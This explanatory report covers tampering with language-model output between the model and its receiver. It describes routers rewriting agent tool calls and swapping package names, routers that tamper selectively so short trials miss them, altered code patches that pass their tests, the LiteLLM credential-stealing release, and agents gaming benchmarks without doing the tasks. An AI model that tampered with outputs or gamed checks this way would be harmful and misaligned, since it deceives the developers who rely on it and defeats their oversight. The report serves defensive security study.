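# Output tampering, recursive pollution and provenance in language-model pipelines

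## How a model's answer reaches its user, and where it can change

A large language model is a program that takes some text, computes which fragment is likely to come next, and writes by repeating that step. Most people use one through an application, which sends their request over the internet to the company that runs the model and gets the answer back the same way. Several programs, and often several companies, handle that answer before anyone sees it. The pipeline is the chain from training data through the model and its serving software to the application. The receiver, at the end of the pipeline, is the person who reads the output or the program that acts on it.

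Researchers disagree about what a receiver must know before using a model's output for anything more than entertainment, such as choosing a drug dose or running a command that deletes files. Some want to know where the answer came from and whether anyone altered it, while others think it is enough to check the answer itself. The dispute depends in part on how the output travels. It can go straight to a receiver within seconds, or it can go onto the web and return months later as training data for another model.

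### One request, step by step

A coding agent is software that calls a language model in a loop, runs the commands the model returns and feeds the results back to it. When a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program that will not build, the agent sends the model that request along with standing instructions from the application's maker, parts of the developer's files, and a list of tools the model may use, such as a command line or a package installer. Whoever controls the application can read and change all of this, and can also read and change the model's answer when it arrives.

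The request often goes next to an intermediary, such as a router, gateway or proxy, that passes requests and answers between a user's software and a model provider. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how a router checks the credential it issued to the customer, picks one of the provider accounts it manages, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. It then relays the answer as it streams back and counts the tokens for the bill. A developer can switch providers by changing one address, and a firm can keep its keys and quotas in one place. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that one open-source router template, New API, had reached 1.25 million pulls, or downloads of the packaged software. The router's operator can read and rewrite the prompt, the developer's files, any passwords in them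 and the model's reply.

The provider's serving software passes the request to a model. The provider decides which version runs and with what settings, while the customer sees only the model's name. Model substitution is serving a different, smaller or altered model under the requested model's name. An intermediary can also do this by sending the request somewhere other than where the customer asked.

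The model then produces its answer one token at a time, each token being a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Harang (2024), in *Practical LLM Security*, notes that the software will eventually draw an improbable token if it draws often enough, and that a token stays in the text once drawn. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a research group on machine-learning security, explained in Decipher's *Q&A* that the same input sometimes produces different answers from the same machine. A receiver who suspects that someone altered an answer therefore learns little by asking again, because two unaltered answers may also differ.

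A filter usually inspects the answer before it leaves the provider. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) describes an output module with a safeguard that revises the model's text to meet ethical standards. The text can thus change, with the provider's approval, before it reaches the internet.

Output tampering means changing a model's output after the model generates it and before the receiver uses it. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data without authorisation. A provider's filter that edits an output fits the definition of tampering, but at least in the provider's view it leaves integrity intact, because the provider authorised the change. The user never sees the original output and usually cannot tell a filter's edit from an intruder's. It is also unclear whose authorisation counts when the provider, the router's operator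 and the user want different things from the same answer.

The answer then goes back through the router. For a coding agent, the most sensitive part of the answer is the tool call, which is structured output that triggers an action in the receiving software, such as installing the widely used JavaScript library lodash. The agent runs the call as it arrives. Xie and colleagues point out that on a developer's machine, such a call carries the developer's own authority. They add that the agent cannot determine from outside whether the router passed on the provider's exact response or a substitute.

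In the last step, an application displays or executes the answer. It may show the answer as a web page, build a database query from it, put it into a script, send it as an email or pass it to another tool without human review, according to the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Insecure Output Handling*. The answer can cause harm at this stage even if nobody has tampered with it. In one scenario from OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025), an entry in a community list of software risks, an attacker writes a prompt that leads the model to return JavaScript. The web application displays the answer exactly as the model produced it, without cleaning it, and the script runs in a visitor's browser. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that the 2026 edition of the list still includes the risk, in tenth place.

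### Why encryption does not cover the whole path

Web traffic normally travels under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. TLS encrypts the data and lets a program confirm which server it has reached and detect any change made in transit. Someone on the same wireless network therefore cannot read the developer's request or alter the reply undetected.

These guarantees hold for a single connection. A request through a router uses two, one from the agent to the router and another from the router to the provider. The router decrypts the data it receives on one connection and encrypts them again before sending them over the other, so it holds the complete request and the complete answer in memory as plain text. Xie and colleagues stress that this is how such a proxy is meant to work. Both connections are properly secured, and the agent's check of the server's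 certificate succeeds, but that check confirms only that the agent has reached the router.

Each additional intermediary adds a connection and another place where the text is unencrypted. Even when a customer deals directly with a provider, the request may first reach a gateway, which ends the encrypted connection and forwards the request to the machines that run the model. Security engineers use the term "trust boundary" for a point where data move from one party's control to another's. A developer who adds a router to simplify key management also adds a trust boundary, usually without changing what appears on the screen.

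A digital signature is a code made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to detect a change to the signed text and identify the signing key. If the provider signed the answer itself, the signature could still expose an alteration after passing through any number of routers. TLS does not leave such a signature on the answer.

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program loaded into a protected area, and a remote party compares it with the expected value. According to Xie and colleagues, attestation establishes the identity of the code but not whether it is harmless. Someone still has to read the published source and confirm that it produces that fingerprint.

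### From published answer to training data

A model's output can also reach users more slowly, through the training data of later models. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted large amounts of model-written text online, and companies have kept collecting web text to train new models. *The Collapse of GPT*, in Communications of the ACM, concludes that some of the training data for language models now comes from language models.

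More people and organizations handle the text on this route than on the first. The person who posts an answer may correct it, shorten it, or leave out that a model wrote it. Other sites copy it. The company that collects it strips the formatting, discards some pages and cuts the rest into pieces for training. Encryption doesn't prevent these changes, because the text is public. The text usually loses its provenance, a checkable record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it. A record attached to a file is easily lost when someone copies only the words. A watermark is a statistical pattern, placed in generated content, that a detector can find. It is meant to keep evidence of origin in the words themselves.

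Synthetic data is training data produced by a model. Developers often make it on purpose because it costs less than collecting human text, and they then know which data is synthetic. Unlabelled machine text in a web collection is harder to manage and can cause recursive pollution, in which model-generated errors return in the training data of later models. McGraw described the sequence to the interviewer Rik Farrow: a model confidently gives a wrong answer, somebody puts it on the internet, and the next large collection includes it. Model collapse is a related but separate problem in which models trained on earlier models' output progressively lose quality or variety, starting with rare cases. A false date that spreads from model to model is recursive pollution even if the later models' writing is as varied as before.

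Tampering on the direct route reaches one receiver at a time, while an error in training data may reach everyone who uses the resulting model. An altered answer can also enter training data if a user publishes it in good faith as the named model's work.

### Wrong, altered, or from another source

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example installs a harmful package in place of lodash. The model may have produced the wrong name itself. People usually call such an error a hallucination, a word McGraw dislikes because it treats software as a person. *New Sources of Inaccuracy* presents these errors as a problem that will last as long as models work by predicting the next token, despite the reductions OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025.

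Alternatively, the model may have correctly written "lodash" before someone on the return path changed a letter, so the command fetched a package with a nearly identical name.

The request may also have gone to a cheaper model that answered under the name of the one the developer chose. Unlike the other failures, this one may still produce a good answer. But the developer did not get the model they paid for, and the tests that persuaded them to rely on that model do not apply to its replacement.

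These cases call for different evidence. A provider's signature would expose the changed letter, but not a harmful package name that the model itself produced, because the signature on that answer would be valid. Checking the package before installation could catch the bad name whoever put it there, but would not reveal a substituted model that happened to answer correctly. Xie and colleagues assume an honest provider and an honest model, and exclude the case of a model that issues a malicious tool call on its own. A claim that some measure makes output "secure" is hard to judge without knowing which failure the measure addresses.

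### BIML's risk analyses of 2020 and 2024

BIML distinguished several of these problems before chatbots were common. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) examines weaknesses in the design of a generic system rather than bugs in a particular product. It divides the system into nine components: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, model, inference algorithm and outputs. It lists 78 risks, some tied to one component and some to the whole system. Four of them concern the routes described here.

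| BIML's label | The risk | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (output 1) | An attacker changes the output stream, most commonly by getting between it and the receiver | Return path |
| Provenance (output 2) | Even a brief or partial attack on output makes the system's trustworthiness plummet | Output as a whole |
| Looped output (output 7) | Output goes out into the world and comes back as input, sometimes as training data | Publication and collection |
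| Data integrity (system 7) | An attacker in the middle tampers with data going to or from a remote component | Any link between distributed components |

The entry on provenance covers only the risk of damage to a system's reputation. Most later work uses the word to mean a record of origin, which the entry does not require. According to the entry on direct attack, tampering may go unnoticed because people often cannot explain a model's output anyway, so they use it with little scrutiny and an odd answer does not stand out.

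McGraw and colleagues rank output integrity tenth among their ten most important risks. Looping, where a system's output becomes part of its own input, is not on the list. Their example of looping is Google Translate, which supposedly trained on web pages it had translated. They report this as rumour in one passage and as fact in another, so their account is weak evidence that it happened. They advise finding and avoiding loops, and warn that loops can form unnoticed when a system draws on public data and also publishes its output.

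Four years later, on January 24, 2024, BIML published a version of its risk list for language models, with 81 risks adapted from the original 78. Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’* reported that recursive pollution now ranked first, and quoted the advice that "ML systems should not eat their own output". BIML's press release, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), paired it with data debt, the problem of training sets too large for anyone to clear of errors and poisoned data.

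McGraw told Decipher that four of the nine components are hidden in a black box that the model's vendor controls. BIML's 2024 analysis traced 23 of the 81 risks to that box. In Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024), McGraw said companies such as Google and OpenAI make these risk decisions for their customers, who don't know what the risks are. An application developer can inspect the return path, or at least choose it, but can't check how much machine-written text went into the model.

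Both rankings express the judgement of a few experienced engineers. They are useful for identifying where a system could fail, but a failure's rank does not measure how often it occurs or how much damage it does.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is whether people rely on a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance for a given task. People can trust a system more or less than it deserves, and the 2020 analysis has an entry for each case. Under overconfidence, McGraw and colleagues describe users who treat a model's output as highly reliable once it is part of a larger system, and are then less likely to notice an attack. Under loss of confidence, they describe users who see a few mistakes and abandon a system that on average does better than the alternatives.

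Trustworthiness also depends on the task. A model that drafts good emails may be a poor source of drug doses. Even a model that is good at both offers its user little protection if the operator of a router between them rewrites its answers. A provenance label can make users trust an answer more without making it more accurate. A user who sees "verified" beside an answer needs to know whether the label refers to the sender, the path or the content.

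## Four views of what makes model output fit for serious use

Engineers, mathematicians, editors and philosophers disagree about what a receiver needs before acting on a model's output. Some want proof of where it came from, some want its content checked, and some want a person to be accountable for it. Others think a text predictor is the wrong tool for serious work, whatever the safeguards.

### Origin first

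The origin-first view is that nobody should use output for anything consequential until they can show which model produced it and that nobody changed it in transit. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise version of this argument. It represents a response as r = (x, c), where x is the prose a developer reads and c is the part the agent executes, such as a tool call. The agent never checks whether c came from the model, so it would also run a substituted command in the right format.

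Training a model to behave well affects only what the model generates, but the agent acts on what it receives, which a router may have rewritten. The user lets the router read the traffic to forward requests, but never agrees to let it change commands. Inspecting the command may not reveal a change, because a substitute can be valid and plausible. Luo and colleagues conclude that the provider must sign the executable part before it reaches the router, and that the user's machine must verify the signature before the agent acts. Email already has a comparable standard, DKIM, for messages that pass through untrusted mail servers. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), a study of routers, reports that no model provider enforces this kind of protection.

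BIML warned in 2020 that even a brief attack on output can make trustworthiness plummet. McGraw and colleagues give no measurement of this effect, but simple arithmetic supports the warning where mistakes do serious harm. Suppose an attacker alters a share q of the answers and the receiver cannot tell which. If acting on a good answer gains B and acting on an altered one loses D, acting is worthwhile on average only when (1 − q)B > qD, or q < B/(B + D). For a command that saves one minute when genuine and causes a thousand minutes of repairs when altered, the limit is about one answer in a thousand. A few altered answers can therefore make every answer too risky to use until someone can identify the altered ones, which a signature would allow. The same attack hardly matters where an error does little harm, as in a list of possible essay titles.

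Supporters can extend the argument to training data. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models cannot currently trace an answer back to its original data, and that the major developers do not disclose where their data comes from. In *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024), McGraw proposed that regulators require something like the ingredients list on a can of food, so that a buyer could ask why a model contained text from the forum 4chan. He thought such a label would give people some idea of what the machine had become, though it would not explain how the machine works.

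The main objection is that a wrong answer can carry a valid signature, as in the lodash example. A signature therefore helps only a receiver who already has some reason to rely on the sender.

### Content first

Web developers have long known not to trust user input. Auth0's *OWASP LLM05 Improper Output Handling* extends that caution to model output, and places the weakness in the application rather than the model. James Wickett, chief executive of DryRun Security, said in Help Net Security's *LLMs are everywhere in your stack and every layer brings new risk* that the hardest part is to stop thinking of the model as the brain and to treat it as "untrusted compute".

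Supporters argue that output can be wrong or harmful whoever sent it, because an honest model makes mistakes and an outsider can plant instructions in a document that the model reads. As with the lodash package, a check before use can catch a bad answer whatever its cause, so supporters would rather work on such checks than on identifying the sender.

Formal mathematics is the best example. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions and proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks every step. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a Lean proof to a certificate in cryptography, because the same kernel accepts or rejects it whether a human or an AI found it. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, described in a 2026 talk titled *Lean* how the mathematicians Alexeev and Mixon resolved a $1,000 prize problem of Paul Erdős with a proof that ChatGPT wrote in Lean. Without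 the verifier, he added, "an AI said so" is not mathematics. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), he also says that mathematicians like Lean most because it lets them work with people they have never met. The ChatGPT proof would be just as valid if it had passed through a router or come from a stranger.

Lean's kernel establishes that a proof supports the statement as written in Lean, which may not be the statement its writer had in mind. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (Naskręcki, 2026) warns that a green checkmark can certify the wrong theorem. Lean's reference manual adds that the result of one of its checking tools is meaningful only if the people who wrote the imported libraries were not cunningly malicious, so checking a proof in Lean still depends partly on the origin of the code.

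Outside mathematics, checks usually cover less. A program can pass its tests and still have a security hole that nobody thought to test for. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* also objects that lists of permitted commands, and reviews of the response by a second model, both assume that the response is the provider's own. This goes too far for permitted lists, since a list blocks a forbidden command whoever wrote it. The objection does hold for harmful commands that the list allows, and for a review whose verdict travels back through the same router, because the operator could rewrite the verdict too.

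### Responsibility first

Nothing can check a newspaper article or a legal brief the way Lean's kernel checks a proof, so editors and courts have traditionally made someone answer for the text. No reader can verify every claim, but a person who may lose a job or a licence over an error has a reason to check the claims that matter, and anyone the error harms knows whom to approach. A court cannot fine a model, so on this view reliance on a text is justified when an identifiable person or organisation has reviewed it and answers for it, whether or not a machine wrote the draft. Judge P. Kevin Castel applied this principle in 2023 when he fined lawyers over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

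Some companies sell the opposite arrangement. A blog post from CERIAS (2026), Purdue University's centre for information security, criticises marketing in which language models replace software developers, security analysts and compliance reviewers, and the human becomes "an optional component". It warns that people stop scrutinising a claim once enough policy memos and sales presentations have repeated it. For those who put responsibility first, removing the reviewer also removes the person who would answer for the result.

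Responsibility gives people a reason to check model output but not the means to do it. Reviewers see only the output that reaches them, and in the attack that Luo and colleagues built, this is a plausible patch with passing tests, so the developer has no visible reason to refuse approval. Often nobody reviews the output at all. Liu and colleagues found 401 coding sessions already running in an autonomous mode. Holding a developer accountable for a command that deletes a customer's files also does not restore the files.

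### Unfit by nature

McGraw put the last view bluntly in a March 2024 interview with Farrow. He said that language models do not understand, reason or think, and called them "bag of word predictors". Farrow asked why anyone would use one for medicine, since medicine is not about predicting words, and McGraw agreed.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued the point more carefully in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024). They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made with reckless disregard for truth, as when a student who has not done the reading tries to sound knowledgeable. They call it hard bullshit when the speaker intends to mislead others about what they are doing, and soft bullshit when the speaker does not.

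Their central argument has two cases. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it cannot intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, these follow its design, which is meant to produce text that reads as though a person wrote it. Such text will often be true, because people are right more often than chance, but truth is not the aim. In both cases the output is at least soft bullshit. They anticipate the objection that a rock does not care about truth either, and reply that a rock does not produce sentences that look like assertions. They are less sure about hard bullshit, since that argument requires treating a program's function as something like an intention.

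Hicks and his co-authors add that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right. They do not discuss signatures, but their view implies that a secure path would preserve text the model produced without regard for truth.

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts part of this. She says a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. She argues that models can do this but need not if they have suitable guardrails, so the tendency depends on how a particular model is made. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, wants concepts for specific faults instead of a blanket moral judgement.

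*Machine Bullshit* (2025), an experimental paper, made the charge measurable. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers people rate highly, and concluded that this training systematically increases indifference to truth. The result supports the worry behind "ChatGPT is bullshit", but it also supports Fisher, because a tendency that grows with one kind of training is not simply inherent in text prediction. The RLHF tests used versions of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which are small, old models, so the effect may differ in size in current ones.

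Something can also have no regard for truth and still be fit for use. A thermometer has no regard for truth, yet people rely on it because its reading depends on the temperature. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that ChatGPT's text depends on what sounds plausible and only indirectly on the facts. The question is then how closely a model's answers follow the facts in a given kind of work, and the evidence on that has changed since 2024.

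### Which premises later results have overtaken

In 2024 McGraw said that language models do not reason. Hicks and his co-authors quoted other researchers who said the same, and reported that ChatGPT regularly made mistakes on multi-step problems even when connected to the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha. They concluded that attempts to improve accuracy by connecting models to real sources had failed.

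Results in mathematics and programming have made these claims outdated. Naskręcki notes that in about two years machines went from solving almost no International Mathematical Olympiad problems to earning gold-medal scores. In another 2026 talk titled *Lean*, de Moura described a general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, that translated the compression library zlib into Lean. The translation passed the test suite, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input. If reasoning means producing a long chain of valid steps, models can do it. These results don't show whether models understand the steps.

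Hicks and his co-authors doubted that training in step-by-step reasoning would completely solve the problem, and wondered whether the result would still count as a language model or as some broader form of AI. Defenders of the view could still reply that the credit for the zlib proof belongs to the model and Lean together. But they would be conceding most of the practical point, because the model was fit for serious work once something checked its output.

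The newer results are also relevant to the argument for hard bullshit. "ChatGPT is bullshit" compared ChatGPT's development to artificial selection and inferred the program's goal from what its developers selected for. By the same reasoning, if developers reward a model for proofs that a checker accepts, correctness is part of the model's goal, at least when it writes proofs.

Other premises have held up better. Naskręcki points out that a chatbot's proof in ordinary language is not guaranteed to be sound. Progress in mathematics is weak evidence that model output is reliable for drug doses or legal advice, where nobody has a comparably strong checker.

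### "No Security Meter for AI"

A model that withstands known attacks may still be vulnerable to unknown ones, so picking a model with a high safety score may not settle the matter for a buyer, even as models improve. In the 2024 interview with McGraw and Farrow, McGraw objected to an early form of this approach, a White House-backed event at the DEF CON hacker conference where people would attack AI models to test their security. He answered that "you cannot pen test your way to security", where pen testing means hiring people to break into a system.

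BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) extends the argument to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to score models. Published tasks can contaminate later tests, and a benchmark tends to measure narrow performance. Security also depends on the whole system, so a model's score cannot show that the application, router and people around it are secure. BIML cites UC Berkeley researchers who found that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing any tasks.

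BIML compares AI security in 2026 to software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on penetration testing and one common kind of bug. Software engineers later began examining code and designs, and then comparing how companies organise their security work. BIML recommends similar processes for AI. It also recommends cleaning up what it calls "WHAT piles". McGraw had explained the phrase to Decipher by saying that a programmer who does not know how to do something can still train a machine on a big pile of examples of what it should do. The security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted the paper's summary in *On AI Security* (2026) and called it a "good report".

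The Berkeley result shows that a high score alone proves little. It does not show that developers usually get their scores by cheating. BIML's broader claim that benchmarks do not work for measuring AI capabilities goes too far, since a proof that Lean's kernel accepts is good evidence of capability if the formal statement is the right one. BIML's remedy rests on an analogy with software, and BIML says only that the remedy will "probably" work for AI.

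The argument counts most against the origin-first view. A signature can prove that an answer came from a particular model, but the buyer often relies on that model because of its benchmark results. Checking each answer before use avoids this problem because it doesn't require confidence in the model as a whole.

### Where the views are compatible

Much of the disagreement disappears once people specify which failure they want to prevent. The safeguards would work as follows for the coding agent asked to install lodash.

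| Safeguard | The model itself names a harmful package | Someone changes the name on the way back | A cheaper model gives the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's signature | Not detected | Detected | Detected only if the signature identifies the model |
| Check of the package before installation | Detected if the check recognises the package as harmful | Detected on the same condition | Not detected |
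| Review by a responsible person | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer | Usually not detected |
| Keeping models out of the task | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

A company could combine the first three views. The provider would sign the command, the developer's machine would verify the signature and check the package, and a named engineer would approve the installation. Someone who thinks models have no regard for truth could also accept this arrangement, since no step depends on trusting the model's output. McGraw also combines views, since he doubts that models reason but still wants an ingredients list for them.

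The four views conflict mainly over what a receiver may do without. Someone who strictly puts origin first would refuse an unsigned command even if it passed every available check. A mathematician would accept an unsigned proof. An editor might publish an article without a signature or a formal check if a trusted writer stood behind it. A strict follower of Hicks and his co-authors might refuse to let a model draft the article at all.

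### The questions that divide them

Evidence can narrow these disagreements on six questions.

- How exposed is the path between the model and the receiver? If people rarely tamper with answers, or receivers easily notice, signatures solve a small problem.
- Can a provider prove which model produced an answer? If not, putting origin first would rule out most present uses.
- Do marks of machine origin last when people copy, edit or paraphrase the text? A signature on the original answer is of little use to someone who finds a reworded passage on a website.
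- Does machine-written text in training data harm later models? McGraw thinks it already does, and in the interview with McGraw and Farrow called any web collection made after 2021 "pretty suspect". If he is right, origin matters even for answers that nobody acts on directly.
- Can checks stand in for origin outside mathematics? The content-first view depends on how many kinds of work have a check that an attacker cannot satisfy with a harmful answer.
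- What do users and the law in fact require? If they mostly ask for a person to answer for the result, the responsibility-first view already describes current practice, whatever its weaknesses.

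## Can answers be altered between the model and the receiver?

Researchers have caught routers rewriting commands sent from a model to a user's machine. They found only a few such routers, nearly all of them free services, so the finding shows that tampering happens but not how often a typical customer would encounter it. Agents do not check for tampering, and the signs developers usually check may not reveal it.

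### How a changed package name gets through

A router holds each answer as plain text between its two encrypted connections, so its operator can change it. Suppose the model answers the developer with the broken build by sending a tool call that runs one command, which installs lodash. The router swaps two letters in the package name and changes nothing else. The agent then receives a well-formed message, over a valid connection to the router the developer chose, with a real tool and a command that the tool accepts. The agent has no copy of the model's original answer to compare with this message, so it runs the command, and the package manager fetches whatever someone has published under the misspelt name.

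The developer may not know who handled the answer. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a blog post based on the full text of *Your Agent Is Mine*, repeats that paper's example of a request that passes through four companies: a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao, a wholesaler of access keys, the router OpenRouter and the firm that hosts the model. The developer configures only the first. Any of the four can change the answer, and the others have no way to notice.

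Liu and colleagues tested whether agents would catch a change. According to Crosley, they built their own router and sent 1,000 tool-calling requests for each kind of attack through each of four agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the four checked the response's integrity. Commands with a substituted package name arrived in a form the agent could use 99.6% of the time. The test did not measure how many of these commands would have run. A permission prompt or a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, might still have stopped them.

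Testing code may not reveal that it has been tampered with. Luo and colleagues changed one part of the code edits that five models returned, so that the code still worked but was less secure. Their main test used 12 real bugs in Django, a widely used web framework, for a total of 60 runs across the five models. The code failed a hidden security check in 69.0% of the altered runs, compared with 10.5% of the unaltered ones. The altered patches passed their public tests in 51.7% of runs, but this rate was measured separately from the security failures, so the two don't show what share of patches were insecure and still passed. Luo and colleagues repeated the test on programming exercises, and 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed their public tests contained the weakness. The exercises are stronger evidence that tampered code can pass its tests, although the researchers ran the router themselves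 and chose what to change.

### What 428 routers did

Liu and colleagues also tested real routers for tampering. They bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley reports that for each router they opened an account, connected a coding agent inside a sandbox and gave it tasks that required running commands, installing packages and changing files. They ran every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, changed files and unusual processes. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it had rewritten a tool call to use a command or package that an attacker controlled.

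One paid router and eight free ones altered answers. Two of the free ones did so selectively. One returned unaltered answers for the first 50 requests, and the other altered commands only when the agent was running without human approval on a project written in Rust or Go. A short trial would not have detected either. The researchers concluded that no test of fixed length can guarantee that a router is harmless.

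The researchers also sent bait credentials through the routers. Amazon cloud credentials that had passed through 17 free routers were later used, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50 was emptied after its key passed through one free router. These thefts did not alter the answers, so a user could not have detected them by comparing answers.

The rates of 3.6% for paid routers and 2% for free ones can't be generalized to all routers, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates accounted for most of the free routers. The researchers excluded enterprise and invitation-only services, and they mention OpenRouter and the open-source router LiteLLM only as background. The paid figure would be imprecise even for a random sample, because one offending router in 28 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%.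 The comparison gives no reason to think that paid routers are more likely to return unaltered answers.

### Honest routers with dishonest suppliers

An honest router operator may still pass traffic to someone dishonest. In the first of two experiments on this, Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators trade access. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens, and the researchers could see more than seven Codex sessions. The provider's records could not always show whether the person who picked up the key was a router operator, someone further along a chain of resellers, or an unrelated person.

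In the second experiment, the researchers set up badly secured routers as decoys on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, after which the decoys became part of routes other people were using. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions, which covered 398 projects or machines. The researchers could have altered commands in all 440 sessions. In the 401 that ran without human approval, a plain substitution would have been enough.

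The decoy study is more informative about exposure than the count of nine offenders. The people in those sessions had presumably picked a router that worked, and their screens didn't show that their traffic now ran through a stranger's machine.

### A later sample without injected code

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 routers that sold access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked for code and installation instructions, screened the answers for suspicious packages, web addresses and commands, and examined each suspicious case by hand. They found no confirmed cases of injected content in 3,332 responses. Assuming the responses were independent, they put the upper limit on the rate of confirmed cases at 0.09%, with 95% confidence.

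That limit applies to the share of responses, but a customer choosing a router needs to know the share of services that tamper. When about twenty services are tested and no offender is found, up to roughly one service in seven could still be injecting code, at the same level of confidence. If 2% of routers were dishonest, as in the free sample of Liu and colleagues, twenty routers picked at random would include no dishonest ones about two times in three. So the two studies do not contradict each other.

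They also sampled different markets. Wu and colleagues required an English interface, public prices, payment by card or PayPal and a deposit of no more than $15. They sent single, harmless requests and never ran the returned commands, so their tests would not have triggered an attack that starts only during an unattended coding session.

In the same tests, four routers returned tool calls although the request prohibited tool use. There were 30 of these calls, 24 from one router, and all were to a dummy tool that did nothing. The official services returned none, and neither did the routers in a second round 11 to 18 days later. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether a router had added the calls, a model had failed to follow the instruction, or a format conversion had gone wrong. Whatever the cause, an agent that runs every call it receives would have acted against its user's instructions.

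Five routers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. Either hidden instructions added to the request or false accounting would explain the difference. Added instructions could change what the model writes, even if no one edits its answer afterward.

### When attackers get into a legitimate gateway

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that many firms run on their own machines, partly to avoid relying on someone else's. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious LiteLLM releases, versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index Python programmers install packages from. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The added code collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a web domain that imitated LiteLLM's own.

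FutureSearch, the firm that first reported the release to PyPI, describes the attack in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned" while hundreds of bots spammed the discussion, which suggested that the attacker controlled more than the package. LiteLLM suspects that the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in its release process. Help Net Security instead attributes the incident to dependency confusion, a trick that makes a package manager fetch the wrong package. LiteLLM's explanation is more reliable because the company investigated its own systems and describes an upload that bypassed its normal release process.

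Firms that used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a packaged copy with fixed versions of its components, were not affected. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* adds that its staff checked the last 20 versions and found no sign of compromise, and that the outside firm Veria Labs reviewed the check.

LiteLLM reports stolen credentials but no altered answers. However, the malicious code was in the gateway's main server program, where it could have changed every answer that passed through. The incident is evidence that attackers can reach this position inside a careful firm, but not that they used it to tamper with answers.

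Crosley describes a later flaw, published in August 2026, that let any user with a valid login to a LiteLLM gateway redirect an outgoing request, along with the firm's provider key, to their own server. LiteLLM had released fixes on August 9. The advisory concerns key theft and does not report that anyone altered other users' answers.

An answer can also change on the user's device. A browser extension with permission to edit pages can replace a sentence in a chatbot's reply after it has arrived intact. The second poisoned LiteLLM release included a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so its code could run on a developer's machine even if nobody started the gateway. Luo and colleagues leave malicious agent software out of their analysis. A signature would offer little protection against such software, which can change the command after the signature is checked or turn the check off.

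### What the receiver can do alone

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a developer can install without help from the provider. The first is a policy gate, which blocks any command that downloads from an unlisted site or installs an unlisted package. The second scores each tool call for unusual features and flags the odd ones. The third is an append-only log, which lets software add entries but not change old ones. Crosley reports the results, which come from artificial test sets that the researchers generated themselves.

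| Defence | Ordinary altered commands | Substituted package names | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Blocks 1.0% of harmless commands |
| Screening of responses | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | Flags 6.7% of harmless commands |
| Append-only log | Recorded only | Recorded only | About 1.26 kilobytes per entry |

The gate would have stopped the misspelt lodash package if it kept a list of packages. A gate that checks only websites would have let it through, because the false package comes from the same registry as the real one. The gate also fails against an attacker who knows its rules. In a simple test, every malicious command from such an attacker got through. The researchers recommend the gate as a coarse filter, the strongest that a developer can install today.

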